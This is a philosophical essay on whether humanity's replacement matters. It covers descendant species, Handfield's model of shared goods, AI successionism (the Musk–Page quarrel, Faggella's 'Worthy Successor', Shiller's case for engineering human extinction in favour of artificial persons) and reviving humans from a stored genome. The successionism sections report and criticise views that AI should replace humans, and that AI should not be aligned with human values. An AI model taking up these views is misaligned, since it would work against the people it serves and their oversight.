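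The woman in the valley will share our history, since her ancestors include the people who first used language and planted crops. A member of *Homo sapiens* living at the same time would have no better claim to that past. Pugh and colleagues say that we share the relevant history only with other members of our species, which is true today but won't be true once she exists. So if shared history ties humans together, it also ties us to her, and gives us no reason to regret that she belongs to another species.

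Our own species came from an earlier species of *Homo*, and hardly anyone considers its arrival a tragedy for the earlier one. We are biased, since we owe our existence to the change, but the woman in the valley could say the same about us.

### Neighbors made of silicon

In the valley case, descent stays the same while biology changes. Savulescu reverses this to attack Williams's idea of loyalty to the species. He asks us to suppose that half the people around us turn out to have bodies based on silicon instead of carbon. They look and talk as they always have, and nobody could tell the difference before the discovery. We also have to suppose that nobody had investigated why so many couples were childless. Grau traces the idea to a similar 1992 thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Carruthers.

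Savulescu expects the discovery wouldn't bother us much. You wouldn't stop loving your husband, and we wouldn't send fewer fire engines to silicon families. He concludes that species membership can't be what matters to us. He thinks that being human is just having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed, and that a preference based on such facts is arbitrary.

Grau agrees that we would go on treating our neighbors as before, but he thinks this shows only that the scientific concept of a species doesn't matter morally. People cared about human beings long before anyone knew about chromosomes. The everyday concept of a human being grew out of how we respond to one another, and it has values built into it. Grau quotes the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who says that this concept "takes little notice of the scientific criterion for homo sapiens". Grau thinks the silicon neighbors would clearly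 count as human in this sense, so a loyal defender of humanity has no reason to exclude them.

Timothy Chappell, another philosopher Grau discusses, thinks we should instead say that we have accepted more than one species as moral persons. This fits Chappell's account of the everyday idea of a species as a population with a common genetic heritage, bodily makeup and way of behaving. The silicon neighbors behave like us but share neither our genes nor our chemistry.

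Grau doubts that much of substance depends on which description we choose. That may be right when the question is whom to rescue, but not when it is extinction. Suppose the carbon half of the population gradually stops having children while the silicon half carries on. On Grau's description humanity survives, while on Chappell's one of two species of persons has died out. Someone who wants humans to last needs to know which of these has happened.

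The everyday concept also has unclear boundaries. Chappell says that it suits creatures like us, who experience time in decades and never see the millions of years it takes for a new species to form. So nobody needed the concept for cases like the valley. If the woman has a face we can read, grows up, falls in love, grows old and buries her parents, most of us would probably call her human without a biological test. If her descendants lived for ten thousand years and communicated by smell, we might not call them human, even if a biologist assured us that they could have children with us.

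Grau's reply therefore defends Williams against the charge of arbitrariness, because loyalty to human beings in the everyday sense isn't loyalty to a set of chromosomes. But it also makes that loyalty less useful to anyone who wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* in particular. The woman in the valley and the silicon neighbors could join Williams's resisters under the banner "Defend humanity", while the kindly aliens with worms on their faces would still be outsiders.

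A critic might object that if "human" already means "one of us, to be treated accordingly", then calling someone human can't explain why we should treat her that way. Slave owners could use a narrow everyday concept of the human just as we use a broad one. Grau can answer that the concept picks out beings with a certain kind of body and life, and isn't merely a mark of approval, since we call even the worst tyrants human. But he then has to say why that kind of life deserves our loyalty, and the obvious answers, such as that it includes love and grief, apply to anyone who lives it, whatever their species.

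### The projects of the last generations

People who start things they can't finish, such as a botanist with a seed bank or a congregation with a half-built cathedral, have another reason to care about what comes after them. In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the strongest reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of whoever is alive near its end. He builds on Lenman and Samuel Scheffler, who thinks many of our activities would lose their value for us if we knew nobody would carry them on.

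Handfield divides the well-being of a generation *i* into two parts:

wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n)

Here *n* is the total number of generations that ever live, and *pᵢ* stands for private goods, such as pleasure and health, which a generation both produces and enjoys. The shared goods, *sᵢ(n)*, depend on what later generations do with that generation's projects, and they can be negative. Handfield thinks our own lives may be worth less if our descendants destroy our best paintings or abandon just institutions for vicious ones.

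Extinction is inevitable in the long run, so some generation will see its projects cut short whatever we do. Handfield argues that this doesn't cancel out the reasons to delay it, because delay benefits the generation that would otherwise have been last. The generation that ends up last can't complain that the delay made it worse off, since it wouldn't otherwise have existed. He calls the reasons to delay partial because they are strongest for the people whose projects are at stake, although a kind outsider would also have some reason to wish those people well.

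Handfield says in a note that the shared goods require cultural continuity, not membership of our biological species. The people who continue our projects needn't belong to *Homo sapiens*, but it would do nothing for us if unrelated aliens in a distant galaxy happened to achieve exactly what we had hoped our descendants would achieve. The table applies his formula to one generation, with invented numbers. Each of four later generations adds 5 if it continues the projects and subtracts 5 if it wrecks them.

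| Who comes next | Private goods | Shared goods | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Four generations of *Homo sapiens* who continue the projects | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Four generations of a descendant species who continue the projects | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Four generations of *Homo sapiens* who wreck the projects | 60 | −20 | 40 |

The second and third rows are equal, so it makes no difference to the last generation of *Homo sapiens*, if there is one, that its children belong to another species. The exception would be a generation whose main project was to keep the species going. Its members would lose something when the species changed, but other people needn't share that project.

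Like Lenman, Handfield doubts that a longer existence is better for a species in itself. He compares an imaginary human history in which a population the size of New York lives for a relatively short period with one in which a population the size of Swindon, an English town, lasts far longer. Every life in one history corresponds to an equally good life in the other. He sees no reason to prefer either. If he is right, it doesn't matter in itself how long *Homo sapiens* lasts before it turns into something else.

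Handfield thinks the reasons to continue will eventually conflict with reasons to stop. The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable long before it swells into a red giant in some five billion years, and other stars will burn out too. At some point every future life will be wretched. The people alive then may still want children to carry on their work, although from an impartial point of view it would be better if those children never existed. Handfield calls this a tragic conflict.

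Handfield assumes in his model that only *Homo sapiens* will continue our culture. If another species could continue it, a change of species could postpone the conflict. On an Earth too hot for bodies like ours, people might alter their children's genes to let them live comfortably in the heat, even if those children could no longer have children with anyone unaltered. The parents would be ending *Homo sapiens* to spare their grandchildren a miserable life, and on Handfield's account they would lose nothing by it as long as the grandchildren kept up the seed bank and finished the cathedral.

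## Artificial persons in place of humans

In April 2026, Elon Musk told the jury in his lawsuit against OpenAI about an argument he once had with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. By Musk's account, reported in Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page said that would be fine "so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk called this insane, and Page called him a "speciesist".

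Musk is our only source for Page's answer. He had told the story before, in interviews and to his biographer Walter Isaacson, but, according to TechCrunch's *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship*, never under oath. The story also helped his case. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI exists because of Page's insult. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had been happy with a for-profit OpenAI while he thought he could control it.

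Reports disagree even about the year of the quarrel. Fortune (2023), following Isaacson, puts it at a birthday party in 2013, while *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) puts it at Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015. In the latter version, Page described a future in which humans merge with machines, many kinds of intelligence compete for resources, and the best win, as some of the more than 30 guests listened. Humans might lose such a competition, but describing it is not the same as saying it would be fine if everyone died. Page doesn't seem to have given his own account in public.

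Musk himself expects machines to far surpass us. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports his view that humanity might succeed by serving as a "biological bootloader" for superintelligent machines (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer). But in a December 2026 interview, which 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) summarizes in Chinese, he still sided with "team human" and said that ideally such machines would watch over us. So he and Page may largely agree about what is coming, but they disagree about whose side to be on, the question Williams thought would remain at the end of his alien story.

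### Hoping for the end and not minding it

If Musk remembers the conversation correctly, Page said only that it would be no great loss if AI replaced humans, not that it should. Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025) quotes Torres's names for these two attitudes. *Pro-extinctionism* is the claim that something else should replace our species, and *extinction neutralism* is the claim that our species' survival doesn't much matter once posthumans have arrived. Headlines tend to blur the difference. Landymore's article is titled *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, but its text says only that some of these figures are "pretty okay" with the idea.

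The roboticist Hans Moravec is more enthusiastic, writing that our genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" by producing machines that will take our place, and that we should welcome a future in which these "children of our minds" flourish. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* sets this view beside that of Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, who thinks that succession to AI is inevitable and that we shouldn't resist it. Inevitability is a poor reason to welcome something, since death is inevitable and we still use medicine to delay it. Moravec's comparison with children is a better argument, because parents expect their children to outlive them and don't regard that as a defeat, though they don't usually have children in order to be replaced by them.

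In September 2025 an AI market researcher, Dan Faggella, held an invitation-only symposium in New York about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and reported on it in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026). She calls the people she met there "AI successionists", and reports that some of them worked for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella told the attendees that consciousness is like a flame, perhaps the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is a torch carrying it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have blissful experiences that we can't imagine, he thought we should let it.

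On this view, humans are valuable only because of what they carry, so a better carrier could replace them without loss. But even if Faggella is right about that, humans could pass on what they carry without dying out. A universe with human minds and machine minds contains more of what he cares about than one with the same machine minds and no humans. He needs some reason to think we can't have both, and Shiller offers one.

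### Shiller's argument

Shiller assumes that we will be able to build minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way we choose, so that they could fall in love or write novels full of self-doubt. He also assumes that we could fairly easily leave out our vices and frailties. Evolution shaped us to survive, not to be happy, which is why we grow old, want things we can't have and are cruel to one another. He sees no reason why every intelligent being must be like that.

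To these he adds a moral principle, the *Future Beneficence Principle*. If we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who will exist. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. We will be able to create artificial persons whose lives are significantly better than human lives.
2. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and they would do more good if we spent them on artificial persons.
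3. Making this change would cost us comparatively little.
4. We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when it costs us comparatively little.
5. So once we can create such persons, we should engineer the extinction of the human race and devote our resources to them.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the Earth can support ten billion humans with an average well-being of 60, or twenty billion artificial persons with an average of 90. Total well-being is then 600 billion with humans and 1,800 billion with artificial persons. To outweigh the difference, the existence of *Homo sapiens* would have to be worth more than 1,200 billion, which is twice the total well-being of the humans. But if the artificial persons were no happier and no more numerous than humans, Shiller's argument would give us no reason to prefer them.

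Shiller begins his defense of the principle with a case of harm. Most people think it would be wrong to overheat the planet for our own profit. Yet our choice would also affect who was born, so the people living on the hotter planet would not otherwise have existed. It seems that we can wrong the future without making anyone worse off than they would have been. Shiller then asks why, if we mustn't choose a much worse future for a small gain, we may refuse a much better one to avoid a small loss. The usual answer, that harming people is worse than failing to help them, doesn't apply when our choice determines who will exist, because we are choosing between populations and nobody's well-being rises or falls.

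He adds that most large policies have some good and some bad effects on the far future, so if only the bad ones counted, we could hardly adopt any policy. Benefits to future generations must therefore count for something, but not necessarily as much as harms. Many people will think it worse to leave a ruined planet than to leave a decent one when others could have had a splendid one.

Shiller also compares his view with Savulescu's principle of *procreative beneficence*, that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. Shiller thinks the principle implies that parents should have an artificial child if it would have a better life than a biological one. But few of us think that a couple who could have a healthy child of their own ought to use an embryo from strangers because that child would be even healthier. If a couple may prefer a child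 of their own when that child will have a good life, perhaps humanity may also prefer biological children who will have good lives.

### How the last humans would go

Shiller rules out force and suicide. He imagines each generation raising artificial children in place of biological ones, or having fewer and fewer children until there are none. He thinks people may have a right to go on having human children if they wish. He leaves open whether humanity would do wrong by refusing to make way, but he claims that making way would be "the good and decent thing" to do.

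These limits make it doubtful that *Homo sapiens* would ever die out. If 99% of today's eight billion people accepted his argument, and the other 1% kept having enough children to replace themselves, there would still be about 80 million humans, far more than the token population he would allow for the sake of diversity. The species would die out only if almost everyone agreed, including the children of those who had refused.

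One of the three objections Shiller answers is that our imperfections give our lives depth, because a life without obstacles would be happy but meaningless. He agrees up to a point, but says that designers could give artificial persons whatever troubles were good for them, including neurotic insecurities that made it hard to find love. He thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have exactly the right amount of misery. Nobody teaches a child to manage money badly so that being solvent will mean more to her later. That seems right, though a woman who learned that engineers had given her a gambling problem for her own good might resent it more than a woman who had the same problem and nobody to blame.

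Others think we should use medicine and genetics to improve ourselves. Shiller replies that our bodies weren't designed to be easy to repair, so it will probably be easier to build new persons from scratch, and that even perfected humans would need a great deal of food and space. This engineering forecast could be wrong. Even if it is, defenders of the species can't rely on the proposal to improve humans instead. If we changed our children enough to make them as healthy and kind as Shiller's artificial persons, they might no longer be able to have children with people like us, and so might not belong to our species.

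On diversity, Shiller adds that a large artificial population might leave most of the Earth free to return to its natural state. This is in tension with one of his footnotes, where he finds it about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial creatures, because wild animals suffer so much. Anyone who wanted the warden to save the island voles will object to eradicating animals, whatever they think about replacing humans.

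### Someone to finish the work

Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* gives a different reason to build artificial persons. He thinks they would make *our* lives more meaningful. He builds on what Scheffler calls the collective afterlife, which consists of the people who go on living after you die.

Scheffler argues for the importance of humanity's survival after our own deaths with two thought experiments. In the first, you will live a full life, but thirty days after your death a catastrophe will destroy all human life. In the second, everyone alive becomes infertile, so nobody dies early but no more children are born. He thinks that learning we were in either situation would devastate us and make many of our activities seem pointless. In the second case, everybody you love lives out their natural life, so your despair can't be about their deaths and must have something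 to do with strangers who will never be born.

Danaher's argument, slightly shortened, is this:

1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in our lives.
2. We have a reason to pursue projects that make such a source of meaning more secure.
3. Artificial offspring are more likely than biological offspring to secure a collective afterlife of the kind we need.
4. So we have a reason to create artificial offspring.

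By "offspring" Danaher means beings, not necessarily children, who see the world much as we do and care about similar things but are free from many of our diseases and weaknesses. His model is Lal, the daughter whom the android Data builds in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Danaher doesn't think people must stop having human children, and he allows that moral duties might outweigh the reason he gives.

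He infers from the infertility case that the people who come after us needn't belong to *Homo sapiens*, as long as they continue our art, knowledge and traditions. But the case can't show this, because it removes every kind of successor at once. To test the inference, we would need to add a generation of Lals to the infertile world and ask whether the despair would lift. For a composer it might, since there would still be people to listen. Danaher also gives the example of a scientist whose cure for cancer would lose some of its meaning if nobody was left to need it. Nobody would need it in a world of Lals either, although the scientist could at least be glad that the disease had gone.

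Artificial offspring may also be hardier than we are, but that is a reason to have them alongside humans, rather than in place of them. Suppose humans have an 80% chance of surviving the next thousand years, artificial persons have a 90% chance, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them survives is then 1 − (0.2 × 0.1), or 98%, so someone who wants an audience for her symphony in the year 3000 should hope to have both.

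Scheffler's cases also challenge Shiller's argument, which depends on the end of the species doing us little harm. If infertility would devastate us, a deliberate decision to stop having children might too. Shiller replies that the last humans needn't feel lonely or despair, since they would have the company of their artificial progeny. On Danaher's view, we should expect this if people come to see the newcomers as carrying on their own work. If they don't, the harm could be very great.

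### Human bodies and human loyalties

Finneron-Burns takes the opposite view. She imagines that people transfer their minds to computers (*uploading*) or that AI becomes conscious by itself. She concedes that such beings might make scientific discoveries, enjoy their own culture, never fall ill and have far more leisure than we do. Philosophers like Bostrom and Ord could count them as humanity, but she doesn't, because her definition of humanity requires human bodies. She concludes that it is "no better for intelligent life to continue with no humans" than for humans to go extinct.

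Her definition supports the claim that humanity would be over, but not that the result would be no better than extinction. If artificial people enjoy their lives, that outcome is good for them, while an empty planet is good for nobody. Perhaps she means only that flourishing machines would do nothing to make up for the loss of humans. That is easier to believe, because a happy family next door likewise doesn't make up for a death in your own.

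On her account, human bodies matter because we feel kinship with our own kind. Uploading is a hard case for this explanation. Suppose that a dying woman uploads her mind, and that evening she phones her son, remembers his first day at school and asks whether he has eaten. If uploading preserves her memories, values and consciousness, as Finneron-Burns describes it, few sons would say that this was no better than her death. He would still feel that she was his mother, although she no longer had a human body.

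Nina Panickssery, an AI safety researcher, defends a plain preference for humans, like a preference for one's own family. You can love your brother without believing that he is better than other people's brothers, so she needn't deny that machines would be happier or kinder than we are. But a plain preference gives no reason to anyone who doesn't share it. It doesn't show, for example, that a researcher from a large AI company was mistaken when he told Samuel at the symposium in New York that AIs have learned from human writing, so the human spirit would live on and it would be okay if no humans survived.

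Samuel's answer is close to Williams's. She writes in Vox that value is always value to someone, "and we're valuable to us"; it doesn't come from "some cosmic vantage point". This is a good reply to Faggella, who invited his audience to ask "the cosmic questions". But on this view, the lives of artificial persons would be valuable to them too. Samuel also isn't trying to keep our species as it is. She points out that farming changed the human jaw, and she doubts that it's enough to say, with Pope Leo, that we must "remain profoundly human". She wants a humanism we can use to decide which changes to accept.

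Shiller says his argument can be read as a reason to reject one of its assumptions, and he invites skeptics to say which one. The table lists the assumption that each of his main opponents rejects, including some who weren't writing about him.

| Who objects | What they would reject |
|---|---|
| Skeptics about conscious machines | That we can build minds like ours, or know that we have |
| Skeptics about design | That we can easily leave out human vices |
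| Optimists about medicine | That it will be easier to build new people than to improve ourselves |
| Scheffler | That humans could end their species at little cost to themselves |
| Finneron-Burns | That artificial lives can stand in for human ones |
| Panickssery and Samuel | That we must choose between humans and machines impartially |
| People who think we owe the future very little | The Future Beneficence Principle |

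Shiller finds doubts about whether we could recognize a conscious machine "very reasonable", but notes that even if they were settled, we would still face the moral question of whether to let such machines replace us. He thinks few people believe that we owe the future little. The obvious candidate he sees for something irreplaceable in us is that we are natural, but he considers it ad hoc to treat that as a chief virtue. He doesn't discuss the possibility that we are irreplaceable to ourselves.

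### Worries that aren't about species

Many people who recoil from this future may do so because they fear that the successors won't be conscious, that humans will die or lose any say in the matter, or that the successors will care about the wrong things. These fears are not about the loss of *Homo sapiens* itself, and we could settle all of them without keeping any humans.

If the successors aren't conscious, nobody will enjoy the symphonies they write. Danaher replies that we can't observe consciousness directly in other people either. We infer it from their behavior, and he thinks we should do the same with artificial offspring. But we also know that other people have brains like our own and that nobody built them to seem conscious. A machine that has learned from human writing may talk convincingly about joy because so many people have written about it. Shiller says in a footnote that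 we should expect similar experiences when similar behavior results from similar mental processes, which is a better test than behavior alone but harder to apply.

Doubt about whether artificial persons would be conscious matters a great deal because replacing humans would be irreversible, and if the replacements felt nothing, nobody would be left to notice the mistake. In the earlier example, humans had a total well-being of 600 billion and artificial persons 1,800 billion. If the existence of artificial persons is worth nothing unless they are conscious, replacing humans has the higher expected value only if the chance that they are conscious is above one in three.

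The quarrel between Musk and Page is mainly about death and coercion. Musk says he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. As with Williams's aliens, one can object to the killing without being a speciesist. We could test whether someone who objects is biased toward our species by asking what they would say if humans planned to wipe out billions of conscious machines. A person who condemned both would be giving everyone's interests equal weight.

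People could object to being replaced without their consent even if nobody died violently. At Samuel's symposium, a biologist looked forward to a merger of humans and AI that only a select group would make it through. Faggella told a guest who wanted AI to remain a tool that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. Shiller's limits would rule out forcing the change on everyone else. But the objection would be just as strong if a small group of humans decided, without asking, to replace everyone else's descendants with their own.

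Successionists disagree about what the successors should value. Shiller's artificial persons are loyal, wise and good-humored because somebody carefully designed them that way. Many of the people Samuel met think it is wrong even to align AI with human values, because machines could become our moral superiors. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the effective accelerationism movement, speaks of "having faith" in the universe's drive toward greater intelligence. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* attributes to Page the view that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

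But intelligence can serve cruel ends as well as kind ones, and a contest for resources rewards whoever is best at getting them. If the best intelligences win, as Page reportedly said, they may be best only at getting resources. Someone who wants a worthy successor has to say what would make it worthy and how we could check, rather than let the competition decide.

### A daughter made of silicon

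Suppose that nobody has any of these worries. Over two centuries, more and more couples freely choose to raise artificial children. There is excellent evidence that the children are conscious. They squabble, learn the piano and grow up to be kind. There are as many of them as there would have been humans, and their lives are about as good. Eventually the last human dies of old age, with her artificial daughter beside her.

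Someone might regret the loss of experiences that depend on having a human body, such as pregnancy or smelling dinner when hungry. But Shiller's designers could give artificial persons bodies that ate, grew old and died. The more of these experiences they included, the more their creations would resemble the silicon neighbors in Savulescu's thought experiment, whom we would still love after learning what they were made of. So this regret is about a way of life and needn't be about *Homo sapiens*.

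The designers can't supply descent. The woman in the valley descended from us, unlike the aliens who looked after our libraries. The artificial daughter falls in between, because humans made her and brought her up but nobody gave birth to her. She is a little like an adopted child. A couple whose children are all adopted may be sad that none of them inherited a great-grandmother's nose, and it would be unkind to tell the couple that they shouldn't be. But few of us would say that their family had died out, or that the world was worse for having these children in it instead of biological ones.

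The last woman's great-grandparents might still have preferred human grandchildren, even if they had known how well everything would turn out. They could have appealed to loyalty, or to Cohen's bias toward keeping valuable things that already exist. Pugh and colleagues would say that this reason is weak and comes second to our duties to persons. But before any artificial persons existed, the great-grandparents had no such duties to them. Shiller would object that people who don't yet exist when we heat the planet are in the same position, and that we can still do wrong by the future. But overheating the planet leaves people with bad lives, whereas the great-grandparents would have left behind humans with good ones. If human lives were going to be wretched, it would be much harder to justify having human children when happier artificial ones were possible.

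Loyalty to humans can justify much less once artificial persons exist. A couple who decide to have a human child don't give anyone's interests less weight than they deserve. But if a million artificial persons were already alive, and humans switched them off to free land for their own grandchildren, it would be fair to call that speciesist.

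## Humans recreated from a stored genome

The artificial daughter might one day miss humans and want to bring them back. She could find part of what she would need in a salt cave at Hallstatt, in Austria, which holds a small transparent disc containing the full human genome. Scientists at the University of Southampton in England recorded the genome in 2024 on the disc, which they call a 5D memory crystal. They hope that someone could use it to revive humanity thousands, millions or even billions of years after its extinction.

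A laser writes the data as tiny voids inside the disc, with details as small as 20 nanometers. The voids encode data in five dimensions, three from their position and two from their optical properties. The genome has about three billion letters, and the team read each one 150 times to ensure accuracy. According to the University of Southampton's *Human genome stored on 'everlasting' memory crystal* (2024), the disc can withstand temperatures of up to 1,000 °C and long exposure to cosmic radiation, and it is forecast to keep its data for billions of years.

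The finder might be another species or a machine, and might know nothing about us. So the team engraved a key showing four chemical elements, the four bases of DNA, the double helix, and how genes fit into a chromosome that can go into a cell. To indicate which species the data describe, they borrowed from the plaques on NASA's Pioneer spacecraft.

The university concedes that nobody can yet make a human, or any plant or animal, from genetic information alone. The closest achievement it mentions is a synthetic bacterium from 2010. Peter Kazansky, who led the crystal project, describes this kind of work as putting synthesized genetic material into an existing cell.

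Anyone who could find the crystal, work out the key and bring up a human child would almost certainly be a person. So the crystal can't bring persons back to a world that has none. At most it can add humans to a future that would otherwise have only non-human persons, which makes it a good test of what the species adds.

### What a sequence leaves out

DNA cannot develop into a human on its own, so the revivers would have to put it into an egg cell. There would be no human eggs left, but they might use a chimpanzee's, if there were still chimpanzees. The egg would also have to supply mitochondria, which provide a cell's energy and carry a few genes of their own. The embryo would then need a womb, or a machine that did the same job.

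Piotrowska (2018), in *Meet the new mammoth, same as the old?*, describes similar difficulties in reviving the woolly mammoth with the help of Asian elephants. Elephant mitochondria might not work properly with mammoth genes, which could make the calf ill or kill it. The surrogate mother's diet, hormones and stress could affect when the calf's genes switched on. Baby mammoths also got the microbes they needed to digest plants by eating their mothers' dung, and they learned how to live from other mammoths.

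Human babies depend on others even more. A child nobody talks to doesn't learn to talk. If the revivers fed the first children but taught them nothing, the children might grow up barely able to reason, like the victims of Finneron-Burns's virus. Later generations would probably do better. In the late 1970s, schools in Nicaragua brought together deaf children who had no common language, and the children created a new sign language. Revived humans could presumably invent languages too, but they wouldn't recreate earlier ones such as Spanish or Swahili.

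The revivers would also need genetic variety. Three billion letters is roughly the length of one set of human chromosomes, and each of us has two sets, one from each parent. A child made by using the same set twice would have two copies of every harmful recessive gene in it, and so would every other child made from it that way. To found a healthy population, the revivers would need genomes from many people, or would have to invent the variations themselves.

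Frozen embryos would solve several of these problems. Fertility clinics keep them in liquid nitrogen, and women have given birth to healthy children from embryos stored this way for decades.

| | Genome on the crystal | Frozen embryos |
|---|---|---|
| **Egg cell and mitochondria** | Missing | Included |
| **Genetic variety** | One genome | A different genome in nearly every embryo |
| **Womb** | Missing | Missing |
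| **Gut microbes** | Missing | Missing |
| **Care, language and culture** | Missing | Missing |
| **How long it lasts** | Billions of years, by its makers' estimate | Decades so far, and only while someone looks after the freezer |

### Can a species come back?

Suppose the revivers overcome all these problems and use the crystal's data to create a village of healthy children. Whether the children belong to *Homo sapiens* depends on what kind of thing a species is.

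*Homo sapiens* could be a class defined by traits, as gold is the class of atoms with 79 protons. The philosopher David Hull, who rejected this view of species, explained that the universe may once have contained no gold atoms, but there was gold as soon as atoms of the right sort formed. A class can be empty for a while and then have members again. If *Homo sapiens* is a class, the village children belong to it as long as they have the right traits, however they came by them.

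It's hard to say which traits those are. In *A Pragmatic Approach to the Possibility of De-Extinction*, Slater and Clatterbuck point out that the traditional version of this view seriously overestimates how genetically similar members of a species are. The interbreeding test avoids that problem and allows for a gap in a species' existence. The villagers would pass it if they could have had children with us.

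Hull and the biologist Michael Ghiselin thought that a species is an individual, more like a company than like gold. A company continues as its employees come and go, and people are part of it because they are connected to the rest, not because they resemble them. Individuals begin and end, and Ghiselin held that an extinct species, like a dead animal, never comes back into existence. Hull imagined wild turkeys producing birds genetically identical to dodos, and concluded that these would be a second species for biologists who define species by descent.

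The philosopher Julien Delord applies the same reasoning to animals produced in laboratories. Piotrowska reports that he thinks even an animal born from a frozen egg and frozen sperm wouldn't bring back its species if all the living members had died. In *The nature of extinction* (2007), Delord also discusses an apparent paradox, on which no species can come back from extinction. If the new animals belong to the old species, there was only a gap and never a real extinction, and if they don't, the old species is still extinct. Slater and Clatterbuck see no paradox, because they call a species extinct when it has no living members, which leaves open whether it will have some later.

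Delord compares a revived species to a clone of Hitler, who would not be Hitler. Slater and Clatterbuck reply that the clone would presumably still be human, and that reviving a species requires new members, not the same ones as before. They add that even individuals can have gaps in their existence. If a repairer takes your watch apart and reassembles it, you get the same watch back. This analogy fits frozen embryos better than the crystal, because if the repairer threw the pieces away and built another watch from the drawings, you would probably say you had a new one.

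Piotrowska draws a similar line. She agrees that a species is an individual, held together by reproduction, but she denies that it needs living members at every moment. Some annual plants all die in winter and survive only as seeds, and nobody thinks that a new species appears each spring. Slater and Clatterbuck mention a much longer wait, in which researchers grew fertile plants from fruit tissue that had spent 30,000 years in the Siberian permafrost.

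On Piotrowska's account, reproduction has three requirements:

1. **Overlap.** Some of the parent's physical material becomes part of the offspring.
2. **Development.** That material helps the offspring develop the ability to reproduce.
3. **Persistence.** The material, or copies descended from it, would pass to the next generation too.

A child from a frozen embryo can meet all three. A child from the crystal fails the first, because the revivers would build her DNA from new chemicals and nothing in her would ever have been part of a human body. Piotrowska borrows a comparison with a painted copy of the *Mona Lisa*, which is made by the painter rather than by the original painting. Similarly, a technician makes synthetic DNA, whereas in ordinary reproduction the parent's own DNA produces the copy.

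She also quotes the philosopher Alastair Gunn, who found it odd that a species could go extinct when somebody erased a disk. It would be just as odd if *Homo sapiens* went extinct when somebody smashed the crystal, long after the last human had died. But this is an objection only to the idea that the species survives in the crystal. One can instead say that the species is extinct while only the crystal remains, and exists again once the children are born.

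Campbell (2017), in *On the Authenticity of De-Extinct Organisms, and the Genesis Argument*, rejects the distinction between material and information. He calls revival "highly delayed, human-assisted reproduction", and his main example is the huia, a New Zealand songbird that hunters wiped out. Scientists could read the DNA of a stuffed huia in a museum and paste synthetic copies of its genes into the cells of a related bird. Campbell thinks the chicks would be descendants of the stuffed bird because their genes would be copied from it. The scientists would have built the chicks without designing them, as builders do when they copy an existing house, and the design would still have come from evolution.

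Odenbaugh, in *Philosophy and ethics of de-extinction*, compares revival with in vitro fertilization (IVF), which also needs technicians. IVF babies are plainly members of *Homo sapiens*, Odenbaugh argues, so human help doesn't break the link between generations. This is a good argument for frozen embryos, but IVF uses real eggs and sperm, so the comparison doesn't settle whether people recreated from the genome stored in the crystal would be *Homo sapiens*.

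A family case might count against Piotrowska's requirement of material overlap. Suppose a man stores sperm before an operation and dies. The sample spoils, but doctors rebuild its DNA exactly from the sequence the clinic has on file, and his widow uses it to have a child. It's hard to believe she would deny that the child was his. She would care that the child had his genes *because* they were his, not whether any of his atoms had survived. The requirement is also surprisingly easy to meet. In one common way of copying DNA, each new double strand keeps one strand from the old one, so there is overlap. If technicians instead read the old strand and type its letters into a synthesizer, there is none. Under the requirement, two babies could have identical genes, but only the one whose DNA was copied the first way would continue the lineage.

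Siipi and Finkelman (2017), in *The extinction and de-extinction of species*, sort the possible verdicts into four. The table applies them to the village.

| Verdict | Do the villagers belong to *Homo sapiens*? | Was the species ever extinct? |
|---|---|---|
| **Replication** | No, they are copies | Yes, and it still is |
| **Re-creation** | Yes | Yes, and it still is |
| **Non-extinction** | Yes | No |
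| **Literal resurrection** | Yes | Yes, until the children were born |

Re-creation sounds contradictory, and Siipi and Finkelman find it incompatible with every definition of a species they consider. They think literal resurrection fits definitions based on traits, and that non-extinction may fit both those and definitions based on descent. If the villagers count as *Homo sapiens*, our extinction wasn't terminal, because the population didn't stay at zero forever.

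### A wild goat and five wolves

Researchers in Spain have come closest to reviving an extinct animal with the Pyrenean ibex, or bucardo, a wild goat. A falling branch killed the last one, a female named Celia, in January 2000 (Campbell and Whittle 2017, *Resurrecting Extinct Species*). Researchers had frozen some skin from her ear a few months earlier.

Folch and colleagues removed the nuclei from domestic goats' eggs and replaced them with nuclei from the cells of the last Pyrenean ibex. *First birth of an animal from an extinct subspecies* (2009) reports that they made 439 embryos this way and transferred 208 of them to 57 females. Seven became pregnant, and one carried a kid to term. It was born by caesarean section in July 2003 with defective lungs and lived for seven minutes.

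If the cloned kid was a bucardo, the bucardo has gone extinct twice. Campbell and Whittle suggest that we could see her as Celia's identical twin, born late to a different mother. Her mitochondria came from a goat, but that needn't stop her from being a bucardo. Odenbaugh mentions brown bears on three islands that have the mitochondria of polar bears and are still brown bears. Likewise, a child with a human genome who grew from a chimpanzee's egg would still be human.

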